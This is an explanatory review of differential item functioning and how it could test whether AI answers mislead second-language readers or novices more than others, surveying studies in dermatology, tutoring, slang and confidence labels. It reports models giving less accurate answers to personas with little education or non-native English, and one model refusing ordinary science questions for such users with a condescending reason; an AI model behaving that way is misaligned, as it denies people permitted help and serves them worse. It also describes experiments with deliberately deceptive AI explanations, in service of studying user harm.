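# Testing whether AI outputs mislead some groups of users more than others with differential item functioning

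## What differential item functioning is and how it applies to AI outputs

A test question has differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups who are equally good at the subject of the test have different chances of giving a certain response. Test developers look for DIF to find exam questions that put women, ethnic minorities or learners of the exam's language at a disadvantage unrelated to the subject. The same comparison could show whether an answer, explanation or warning from an AI system misleads second-language readers, novices or some other group more than it misleads comparable people outside that group.

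A mathematics question might ask for the tip on a restaurant bill. Someone who is still learning English may know "tip" only as the pointed end of an object and get the question wrong, even if they can work out 15% of a sum. *Checking Equity* (Martinková et al., 2017), a tutorial on DIF for people who write biology tests, takes this example from Martiniello and Wolf, who described students failing mathematics questions that they could answer correctly in an interview. The question measures both arithmetic and vocabulary, and English learners and fluent speakers differ in vocabulary.

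### Raw gaps and matched gaps

In testing, an item is a single scored question. The reference group is the comparison group, here the first-language readers, and the focal group is the one that may be at a disadvantage, here the second-language readers. Impact is the difference between the two groups' results on an item before any matching. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, gives the example of an item that 62% of males and 48% of females answer correctly, an impact of 14 percentage points. Impact alone doesn't show whether the item is flawed, because the groups may differ in the ability it measures. Differential item functioning (DIF) is the difference that remains between members of the two groups who have the same value of a matching variable, which in ordinary testing is usually the total test score.

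Two invented cases show how widely impact and DIF can differ. Each has 200 readers per group and only two levels of mathematical ability.

| Case | Group | Strong at mathematics, correct | Weak at mathematics, correct | Whole group, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap without DIF | First-language | 135 of 150 (90%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Raw gap without DIF | Second-language | 45 of 50 (90%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
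| DIF without a raw gap | First-language | 45 of 50 (90%) | 75 of 150 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| DIF without a raw gap | Second-language | 105 of 140 (75%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

In the upper example, the second-language readers trail by 20 points only because fewer of them are strong mathematicians. At each level of mathematical ability, the two groups do equally well. In the lower example, the second-language readers do worse at both levels of ability, but the group totals are identical because their group contains more strong mathematicians. Comparing only the totals would make the item look fair.

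Real data show milder versions of both patterns. Martinková and colleagues looked at a 20-question test of homeostasis, the body's way of keeping its internal state steady, on which 246 men averaged 12.70 and 405 women averaged 11.92. Three methods found no item with DIF. *Checking Equity* concludes that the test is fair and that the gap reflects a difference in understanding, which is a little strong, since a sample of that size could easily miss moderate DIF. To show the opposite pattern, DIF without a gap in total scores, the tutorial simulates 1,000 men and 1,000 women with identical distributions of total scores, averaging 11.60. Two of the 20 items had DIF, and all the methods flagged them. The tutorial acknowledges that perfectly equal totals are improbable in practice, but partial masking is easy to find. In the mathematics test that Briggs analyses, with about 750 examinees of each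 sex, males lead by 7.6 percentage points on one item, but the difference is negligible after matching. On another item females lead by only 3 points, yet that item has moderate DIF in their favour.

### Odds ratios, and DIF that changes with ability

Most DIF methods measure the difference in odds. The odds of a response are the chance of giving it divided by the chance of not giving it, so 90% correct means odds of 9 and 75% correct means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. In the lower half of the table, it is 9 divided by 3 for the strong mathematicians and 1 divided by one-third for the weak ones, which is 3 in both cases. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The natural logarithm of the ratio, about 1.10 here, is the log-odds difference. It is convenient because it is zero when the groups are alike and changes only its sign when they are swapped. Sources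 differ on which group's odds go in the numerator, so a ratio of 3 in one can appear as one-third in another.

The item in that example has uniform DIF because the difference in log-odds is the same at every level of the matching variable. The difference in percentage points is 15 for strong readers and 25 for weak readers, so whether DIF counts as uniform depends on the scale, which by convention is log-odds. If the strong second-language readers had scored 90%, like their first-language counterparts, the odds ratio would have been 1 among strong readers and 3 among weak readers. DIF is non-uniform when the group difference changes with ability, as it does here. The difference can even reverse, so that an item favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers, and an average over all levels may then be near zero.

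Odds ratios are easy to misread. Liu and Bradley (2021), in *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, compared 670 American 15-year-olds who spoke another language at home with 4,196 who spoke English there, on 76 mathematics questions from the international PISA survey. With students matched on total score, ten questions showed large DIF, and all ten were harder for the students with another home language. Another question had an odds ratio of 0.55, meaning that these students' odds of answering correctly were 45% lower. Liu and Bradley misread this as the students being 45% less likely to answer correctly. If 75% of the students who spoke English at home got a question right, a ratio of 0.55 would put the other group at about 62%, a drop of roughly a sixth.

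The study is still good evidence that language can affect results on a test of something else. But it sorted students by home language, and many of the 670 may have read English well. If so, the figures understate the problem for students who are still learning English. A second method run on the same answers also flagged five questions as easier for the students with another home language.

### From a flagged item to a judgement of bias

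DIF is a statistical finding, and people judge whether it reflects bias after looking at the item and working out why the groups differ. *Checking Equity* describes a question about childhood illnesses in a Czech medical school's admission test, on which women did better than men of the same overall standing. Experts attributed this to women spending more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

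Noble and colleagues reached the opposite verdict about five questions on a science test for ten- and eleven-year-olds in Massachusetts, judging them unfair. In their 2012 study, which the tutorial also recounts, they started with six questions that experts suspected and found DIF in five. Children from poor households and children still learning English tended to get these questions wrong even when they had shown in interviews that they understood the science. The interviews make this case unusually convincing because they provided a separate check on what the children knew.

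Briggs therefore treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. A test can also be unfair without any DIF, such as when one group never had the chance to learn the material.

### Where the method came from

The most widely used DIF statistic comes from medicine. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, dealt with studies that start from people who already have a disease and look back for possible causes. In such studies, a badly chosen comparison group can produce a false association, and matching people on the factors responsible reduces that risk. Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied the procedure to test items, matching test takers on ability. Swaminathan and Rogers (1990) proposed logistic regression for the same purpose.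 It predicts each person's response from the matching variable, the group and the interaction between the two, so it can detect non-uniform DIF, which the Mantel-Haenszel procedure often misses.

Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, reported that the Educational Testing Service, the large American test publisher, was using the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to detect DIF. They insisted on keeping DIF separate from impact. Mapuranga, Dorans and Middleton (2008), in *A Review of Recent Developments in Differential Item Functioning*, noted that many testing programmes had used essentially the same procedures since the late 1980s. This helps anyone borrowing the method, because its behaviour and failures are well known.

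### From test questions to AI outputs

The same arithmetic works when the item isn't an exam question and the response isn't a correct answer. Suppose a chatbot has told users that they can end a lease early with a month's notice, "barring a fixed-term clause". This fixed text is the output. To find out what people understood from it, a researcher shows it to them and asks whether Dana, whose lease has a fixed-term clause, can leave early with a month's notice. The output and the question together are the item.

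The answer "yes" is a misled response, meaning one that adopts the false conclusion the output suggests. This output is literally true and misleads only readers who misunderstand "barring", but other misleading outputs are false. Someone who answers that Dana can leave if she pays three months' rent is also wrong, but did not get that idea from the output, so this counts as a different error. DIF analyses of exams usually treat all wrong answers alike. For AI outputs, misled responses should be counted separately, because a group that makes more errors of every kind finds the question hard, which is different from finding the output misleading.

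First-language readers are still the reference group, and second-language readers are still the focal group. People are still matched on a score, but it should be an unassisted score, which comes from similar questions about leases that they answer without AI. If they had AI help on the matching questions too, misleading outputs could lower the score that is meant to make the groups comparable.

Now suppose that, among people with the same unassisted score, 40% of second-language readers and 25% of first-language readers answer "yes". The odds of a misled response are two-thirds and one-third, respectively. Dividing the odds for second-language readers, the focal group, by the odds for first-language readers gives an odds ratio of 2, or a log-odds difference of about 0.69.

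If a difference like that held up in a large enough sample, it would mean that second-language readers give more misled responses to this item than first-language readers who know as much about leases. The output might not be the cause, because the question about Dana might itself be hard to read. To rule that out, a study needs a control condition in which people answer the same question without the output or with a correct version of it. The result also wouldn't show which word or feature caused the difference, and a single flagged output isn't enough to show that the AI system as a whole is biased against any group.

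Unlike exam questions, AI outputs often recommend an answer. This complicates the analysis because people vary in deference, their tendency to follow AI advice whether or not it is right. If second-language readers deferred more than other readers, every misleading output might show DIF against them, even if it were plainly worded. That would be worth knowing, but rewriting one sentence would not fix it.

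A finding of no DIF also needs careful interpretation. An output that misleads 60% of both groups has no DIF but is still a bad output. Matching can remove a difference that matters. Novices may believe a false explanation because they know less than experts, and matching the two groups on knowledge removes that difference from the comparison. The impact and the harm to novices would still be real. DIF measures only whether an output misleads a group more than its members' knowledge of the subject would predict, which makes it better suited to studying second-language readers than novices.

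We can only infer how well DIF methods work on AI outputs, because the evidence that these methods find faulty items comes from exams, where people answer questions unaided.

### Other uses of DIF in AI research

DIF already appears in research on AI, mostly with the AI models themselves as the test takers. The largest example concerns translated benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 language models the 250 school mathematics problems of a benchmark called MGSM in 11 languages, and gave 103 models a broader set of questions, Global MMLU, in seven. They looked for questions that became noticeably harder or easier in translation, after allowing for a language being harder overall. They made this allowance by putting each language on a common scale with English,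 using anchor items, which are items assumed to work the same way in every language. As anchors, they chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages.

Of the remaining MGSM items, 48.3% on average had significant DIF relative to English, with a range from 34% to 63% across ten languages. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, and Swahili reached 69%. These percentages cover only the tested items. If none of the anchors had DIF, the MGSM figure would be about 36% of the whole benchmark. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the leading systems of 2026, which are far larger. Even so, Dhar and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a translated question is still the same question. Their data don't show whether a Swahili speaker is more easily misled by a model's answer, because no human readers took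 part.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies the idea to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. It matches models on their fitted ability to refuse, then compares 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic on each item. It also compares 48 closed models with 33 whose weights are more or less open. A difference after matching would suggest that an item measures something besides refusal. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, instead compares people with machines, using students as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group.

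Other studies check exam questions written by an AI. The people are ordinary examinees, and the AI text is the question itself, not advice they could follow. IEA (2025), the association behind the international school survey TIMSS, included a DIF analysis in a trial of questions from a language model alongside regular TIMSS questions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) reports DIF in two questions of an AI-written course exam. However, its groups were the stronger and weaker halves of the class, split on the same ability estimate used for matching, so the analysis cannot reveal unfairness to any population. For one of the two questions, the reported difference is 76.61 in log-odds, an odds ratio more than thirty digits long. The most likely explanation is that the regression broke down.

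As of December 2026, a small final search had found no published study that runs the test described above, comparing how often particular AI outputs mislead users in matched groups. The search could have missed a study that doesn't use the term DIF. The most similar study it found was *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment in which people looked for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more, or rated themselves as more familiar with the topic, were less likely to end up with the right answer. These effects were estimated across all the wrong answers together, whereas a DIF analysis would test whether each wrong answer misled one group more than another at the same unassisted score.

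## What is known about which users AI outputs mislead

An AI system can leave one group of users with more false beliefs than another in two ways. It can give that group worse answers, or it can give everyone the same answer, which that group misreads more often. In the lease example, a tenant who struggles to write English might ask such a vague question that the chatbot's reply never mentions fixed-term clauses. Another tenant might receive the full and accurate sentence but not know what "barring" means. Plainer wording would help only the second tenant, because the first never received the information.

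DIF can test only whether groups interpret the same answer differently, because it compares people's responses to one fixed output. To test whether some groups get worse answers, a researcher can compare the outputs themselves without recruiting readers. When people chat freely with a model, both problems can occur together, because a vague question can produce a poor answer and the person who asked it may also be less able to spot what is wrong with it.

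### Worse answers for some users

Early evidence that models give some users worse answers came from tests with invented users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of such a user before each multiple-choice question and checked whether the model's accuracy fell. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. Accuracy fell most when the person was both. On the science questions, these effects were weaker, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

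Claude Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. The other two models refused less than 2% in both cases. The reason given in one refusal was that the question was outside "your life experiences in your small village".

These results are dated because developers have replaced all three models. The biographies were also caricatures, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the effect, and few people describe themselves to a chatbot before asking a science question. Nobody read the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a less educated user would have believed the wrong ones. Refusals don't mislead users, although they do leave them uninformed.

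More recent evidence concerns how people write rather than how they describe themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took prompts that people had written to chatbots in Chinese and used a language model to translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling), each on a scale from 1 to 4. The resulting dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 prompt variants, all for writing tasks such as drafting a message or summarising an argument. They ran 34 open-weight models on the same sample of 5,000 variants, and another model graded the responses out of five.

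Responses were 0.04 to 0.14 points better when the prompt was one level higher on one aspect, depending on the aspect. Making a model ten times larger improved responses by about 0.21 points. If the effect is the same at every level, going from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential aspect would improve a response by about 0.42 points, as much as two tenfold increases in model size.

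It is less clear that poor English was the cause. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their responses, and when Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse responses. Content was one of the two aspects that mattered most, and prompts at its lowest level were meant to contain vague, off-topic ideas. A human assistant would probably also respond less well to a request with less information. However, human raters found that the translations mostly kept the original meaning, scoring a sample of 100 at 4.13 out of 5.

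A model wrote the disfluent prompts, rather than learners of English. The grades measured the quality of the responses and not their truth, and someone who receives a dull email draft has had worse service but hasn't necessarily come to believe anything false. The grading model's scores also agreed only moderately with those of two human raters (a correlation of 0.55). As in the 2024 study, no users read the responses.

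### Wrong diagnoses with persuasive explanations

The most detailed evidence on how different people respond to the same kind of wrong advice comes from dermatology. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 lay people each judged whether the marks in 12 photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless moles. An AI model gave a prediction for every photograph, and for each person ten predictions were right and two were wrong.

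Everyone judged each photograph both with and without the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to see different information with the prediction. Some saw it with only a confidence level, while others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. The table shows the changes in accuracy.

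| Shown with the prediction | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, the explanations did 4.8 points more damage than the prediction alone, after adjustment for participants' characteristics (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The extra harm is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

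Because the AI was right five times out of six, the written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare prediction. Based on the figures in the table, they would do better on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that looked only at average accuracy would choose the written explanations without noticing that they misled people more often.

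In one case the AI classified an atypical but harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but atypical moles can have it too. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely contained invented features and more often cited real criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. Such an explanation can lead a reader to a false conclusion even when every detail is close to true.

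Each photograph had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one wrong after a wrong prediction had given the AI's answer. Every such error therefore appears to be a misled response in the sense used here, though some people would have chosen that answer anyway.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. They had to name the disease in a photograph, typing up to three diagnoses with the help of a list of 445 conditions. Each physician again saw 12 cases, and the AI was right in about 79% of them. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to AI errors.

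Xu and colleagues warn that their experiments with lay people and physicians are not directly comparable. The lay people chose between two answers and the physicians among hundreds. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, says in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article by Zewe, that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be led astray. That may be true, but comparing the two groups can't establish it.

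### Did the physicians have any accuracy to lose?

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, whereas the lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their easier task. Even if wrong advice had made every correct diagnosis wrong, the physicians' accuracy would have fallen by only about 11.5 points, so they could not have shown a drop of 21 points.

A proportional comparison is fairer but still leaves the result in doubt. If the lay people started at about 70% correct on the photographs that the AI got wrong, those with written explanations lost about 30% of their correct answers. The same proportional loss among physicians would be 3.5 percentage points. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, which gave about 95 judgements for each kind of explanation. A loss of that size would therefore amount to three or four answers, which an experiment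 this small could easily miss.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the AI misled the physicians. Suppose a photograph shows the rash of Lyme disease, a physician first guesses eczema, and the AI wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea, another skin condition. If the physician switches to pityriasis rosea, they have adopted the AI's false conclusion, but accuracy stays the same because their first guess was also wrong. Such switches could have been common, since nearly nine in ten of the physicians' unaided first diagnoses were wrong.

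The physicians did use the AI's suggestions. With its help, the share of cases in which one of their three diagnoses was correct rose by 43.5 points from 16.1%. Since the AI was right in about 79% of cases, they must have added its correct suggestion in roughly half of those cases or more. They may also have been better at rejecting its wrong suggestions, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they were. Counting how many physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis, with and without seeing it, would show this. The existing data should allow that count because the physicians entered their diagnoses as text.

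### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. They classed participants as deferential if they answered correctly only on cases where the AI was also right. After adjusting for other characteristics, including expertise in skin disease, the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13 points). Greater expertise in skin disease was also associated with less deference.

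This is much better evidence than the comparison with lay people because the groups did the same task, but it is still weak. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from the department where Xu works, resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". That statement is too strong, because it rests on a difference between two groups, and the interval for that difference almost reaches zero.

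The definition of deference also makes the finding hard to interpret. A physician who ignores the AI and gets 11.5% of cases right has about a 74% chance of missing every case that the AI got wrong, and would then wrongly count as deferential. Students probably know less dermatology than physicians, so more of them would count as deferential for lack of knowledge alone. Comparing students and physicians with the same unassisted score would help to separate deference from lack of knowledge.

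The results for lay people have a similar problem. Those classed as deferential were right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, against 72.5% for everyone else. Zewe describes the most deferential users as the worst performers without AI. But the difference is less than one photograph in twelve, and people were classed partly by whether they could correctly classify the two photographs that the AI got wrong. If those two photographs also count towards the unaided score, part of the gap comes from how the groups were defined.

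A DIF study based on these experiments would need to account for the order of events and the number of readers per prediction. In the sample, the deferential share among physicians with written explanations was 19 points higher when the AI's advice came before their own diagnosis, so a fair comparison must use the same order for both groups. The lay participants saw random selections from a pool of 82 photographs. If the AI was wrong on about a sixth of the pool, each wrong prediction had around 90 readers, divided among four kinds of explanation. That is enough readers to test whether written explanations mislead people in general, but too few to learn much about any one explanation.

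### Training, experience and deference

Some medical training doesn't make people immune to misleading AI outputs. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 111 medical students made diagnoses with misleading AI explanations, correct ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, and the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, though a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. All the participants were novices, so the trial can't show whether experienced doctors would have done better with the same explanations.

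*AI Knows Best?* (2025) is the study that comes closest to a matched comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research panel to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. By the study's standard, effective praise is specific and recognises effort. Every participant made judgements without AI help, with only a verdict from GPT-4, and with a verdict plus a written explanation, highlighted text or both. Each condition had 20 judgements, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

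Chen and colleagues report that non-tutors made the same error as the AI 74.4% of the time, against 66.0% for tutors. Those averages include the condition without AI, where people had no advice to follow. Without that condition, the rates are 79.6% and 69.6%, a gap of 10 points. On the same type of question with no AI verdict, non-tutors were wrong 53.6% of the time and tutors 51.6%, a gap of 2 points. So about 8 of the 10 points appear only when people see the AI's wrong verdict.

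The two groups also did about equally well on their own, with 71.4% of non-tutors' answers correct and 69.6% of tutors', so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why non-tutors followed wrong advice. Tutors were less inclined to follow the AI in general. When it was right, they still gave the wrong answer 18.1% of the time, against 10.8% for non-tutors, and they were less accurate overall. The difference seems to come from how readily each group deferred to the AI, rather than from faults in particular explanations.

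Equal group averages do not mean that individuals were matched, and Chen and colleagues did not match them. They also randomised the questions, so people saw different ones. The groups differed in age as well as experience, with the tutors averaging 22 and the others 39. People on a research panel may also be used to completing tasks quickly. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

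Explanations may also affect experienced people more. Adding a written explanation to the verdict raised the tutors' error rate when the advice was wrong from 66.0% to 75.0%, but the non-tutors' only from 75.5% to 79.7%. The gap between the groups roughly halved, which is the opposite of what the dermatology results suggest. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the narrowing could be due to chance.

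Explanations do not always increase reliance on wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people assessed claims with the help of an AI's verdicts. They followed wrong verdicts about as often whether they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or no explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none. The dermatology result may therefore not hold for every task. The study does not show whether some groups of readers are easier to mislead than others.

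### People who consider themselves knowledgeable

In one experiment, people who knew more about the subject of a news headline were easier for an AI to mislead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, asked 1,192 Americans to rate how true statements were from 1 to 5. About half of them rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. They then saw feedback from an AI, which was deceptive about half the time, and could change their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw an explanation generated by GPT-3.

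For false headlines, a deceptive verdict raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added 0.32. Among people who saw deceptive explanations, belief in false headlines was 0.18 points higher for each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge about the headline (p = 0.02). Self-rated knowledge had no such relationship with belief when the deceptive verdict came without an explanation, or when the headline was true.

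The finding is interesting but may not hold up. It came from one of about a dozen tests of whether personal characteristics changed the effect of deceptive feedback. Even if none of them did, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low. Participants also rated their knowledge after rating the headline, and if they had already read the explanation by then, it could have made them feel knowledgeable. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest.

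*The Decision to Verify*, a later study, also found that people who rated themselves more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong. Both studies relied on self-reports, however. Someone who is sure they know a subject may be an expert or may be overconfident, and the two could respond to a false explanation in opposite ways. Danry and colleagues call for an objective test of prior knowledge to settle the question. Their result suggests that a DIF study should not match people on self-rated knowledge.

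### Different languages and second-language readers

Studies of language have mostly compared one language with another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models gave wrong answers in very confident wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Of the answers that GPT-4o worded very confidently, 11% were wrong in English and 15% to 18% were wrong in the other languages.

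They then tested how people respond to such wording. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who spoke both that language and English. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. Participants had to decide whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up themselves.

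When the AI's wording was strongly confident, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on a reply that expressed doubt in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers commonly soften their statements, so a phrase that signals real uncertainty in English may be little more than politeness in Japanese, and translating a warning could weaken it.

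Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people would rely on a confidently worded error by multiplying the rate of reliance by the share of confident answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and that models would be as overconfident about geography as they were on the exam questions used to test them. Both assumptions are uncertain but reasonable for a first estimate.

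The experiment compared the same people in two languages, which is a strength because it rules out differences in personality or knowledge. It shows that English and Japanese wording affect bilingual people differently, but it doesn't compare second-language and first-language readers of the same English text. The wording also differed between languages, so there was no single output whose effect on two groups could be measured. Participants saw no answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether false ones would mislead them.

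*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (Rudinger, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested second-language readers themselves in an experiment on slang. The 234 participants spoke fluent English, and their first language was Spanish, German or Chinese. They learned eight new English expressions from social media posts. One group saw only the posts, while the others also got a definition, a simpler version of the post or a longer explanation from GPT-4.1, or a page from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. Participants then used each expression in a message to an imaginary American friend, and native speakers rated the messages.

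One of the expressions was "reheat nachos", which means to produce a poor copy of someone else's earlier work. The AI's definition gave only the literal meaning, warming up food. Misled by this, one participant wrote a message about a pizza that seemed to have been through the oven twice, and the native speakers gave the message the lowest possible mark for being understandable.

The longer AI explanations helped people write better messages, but no form of help made them significantly better at judging whether someone else had used an expression appropriately. Their judgements differed from native speakers' by an average of 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. The simplified posts made people more confident without reliably improving their messages. Some participants said they could not tell whether the AI's help was correct when a word was entirely new to them.

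These findings fit the idea that second-language readers are easier to mislead, but Rudinger and colleagues had no group of native speakers who learned the same expressions from the same AI outputs. The native speakers who wrote messages for comparison could consult the dictionary entry. A 60-year-old American who had never heard the phrase might believe a definition about warm nachos just as readily.

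A search in December 2026 found no experiment that showed the same misleading AI answers to first-language and second-language readers and measured how many in each group believed them. The strongest reason to expect a difference comes from exams, where the wording of a question can lead students who know the subject to answer incorrectly. It is not known whether the wording of AI answers causes similar mistakes, or how often.

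### Warnings and confidence labels

Labels that tell users how far to trust an answer are also outputs, and can mislead people who misunderstand them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, when the usual dose is 100 mg.

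Some screenshots had no label. Others had links to sources, a label of high or low confidence, a percentage, or a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence averaged 3.62, so the low-confidence label reduced ratings only slightly. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so participants could barely tell them apart. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

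YouGov, the polling company that recruited the participants, balanced the sample by education, age, gender and race. The main analyses compare labels, topics, and right and wrong answers, but not people with different levels of education. The experiment therefore does not show whether the labels work less well for people with less schooling.

Unlike most of the other studies, it had many people read the same AI text. About 860 people saw each of the three wrong answers, though in ten versions with different labels or wording. But participants only rated the answer's accuracy and never had to use it, and the study did not test what they knew about the subject without AI. A difference by education on the physics problem, for example, could simply reflect who remembers that acceleration is force divided by mass, since those people will reject the wrong answer whatever its label.

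Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels of this kind. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so the user didn't need to. Any confident error is likely to mislead a person who reads the label that way. The interviewees were all under 30, and eight people are too few to show whether novices or second-language readers make this mistake more often than others.

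## Building the test: outputs, questions and comparison conditions

DIF can show that an output misleads one group more than another only if many people in both groups read the same words. Exams meet this condition because everyone gets the same questions, but a chatbot may give different replies even to one person who asks the same question twice. A researcher therefore has to choose the outputs in advance and show the same ones to both groups. The study also needs questions that reveal false beliefs, and a control condition that separates the effect of the output from the difficulty of the question.

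### Fixing the outputs

The simplest method is to save a reply and show it to everyone. *The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, is a good example. For each of six factual questions, they sampled GPT-4.1 until it had produced a right answer and a wrong one, then edited the two to give them a similar structure. Each of the 199 participants saw the six questions with answers already displayed, three right and three wrong, chosen at random, so about 100 people saw each wrong answer. Half the participants got a warmer version, with emojis and "Amazing question!" at the top, so only about 50 people saw each version of a wrong answer.

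The drawback of a saved reply is that participants haven't asked the question themselves and, in the strictest version, can't ask the chatbot what it meant. Yazan and colleagues let people keep chatting with the live model after the fixed answer. Nearly 60% never sent a message, and on any given question more than three-quarters sent none. For short factual questions, a fixed reply seems close to what most people would have read in a live chat. But someone with a real lease and several months' rent at stake might ask many more follow-up questions.

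If participants can ask follow-up questions, they also no longer all read the same text. Web searches have the same effect, and most participants in this experiment ran at least one. A researcher can switch these options off, or leave them on and measure the combined effect of the first reply and everything it leads to. The two designs measure different effects, so the researcher has to choose between them before collecting data.

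Wrong AI answers that are suitable for a test are getting harder to find. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that two search-enabled models had both failed, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the team wrote five of the six questions itself, on topics where online sources conflict. Correct answers can also change over time. Suriname had the most forest per person during the experiment, but Guyana overtook it soon afterwards.

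Showing everyone a saved reply also hides any difference in what the chatbot would have written for each group. To measure that difference, a researcher can collect the replies that second-language and first-language users got when asking about the same problem, then show both sets to both groups. Suppose that, in both groups, the replies written for second-language users mislead 40% of readers and those written for first-language users mislead 25%. In ordinary use, second-language users would be misled 15 percentage points more often, yet neither set of replies has DIF. The gap would come from how the chatbot handles imperfectly worded questions. The drawback of this design is that half of the readers get a reply to someone else's phrasing, which may strike them as oddly simple or slightly off the point.

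A third option is to study a set of outputs that share one feature. The researcher could group "barring a fixed-term clause" with other replies that introduce the crucial exception with uncommon wording, such as "save where" or "short of". Each person reads a few of these replies, and the researcher estimates the average DIF across the whole set. The result applies to a habit of wording that a developer could change everywhere, and it depends less on the quirks of one sentence. Each reply should be paired with a version that lacks the feature, in this case one that uses "unless". Yazan and colleagues did something similar with tone by having the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, which kept the facts the same.

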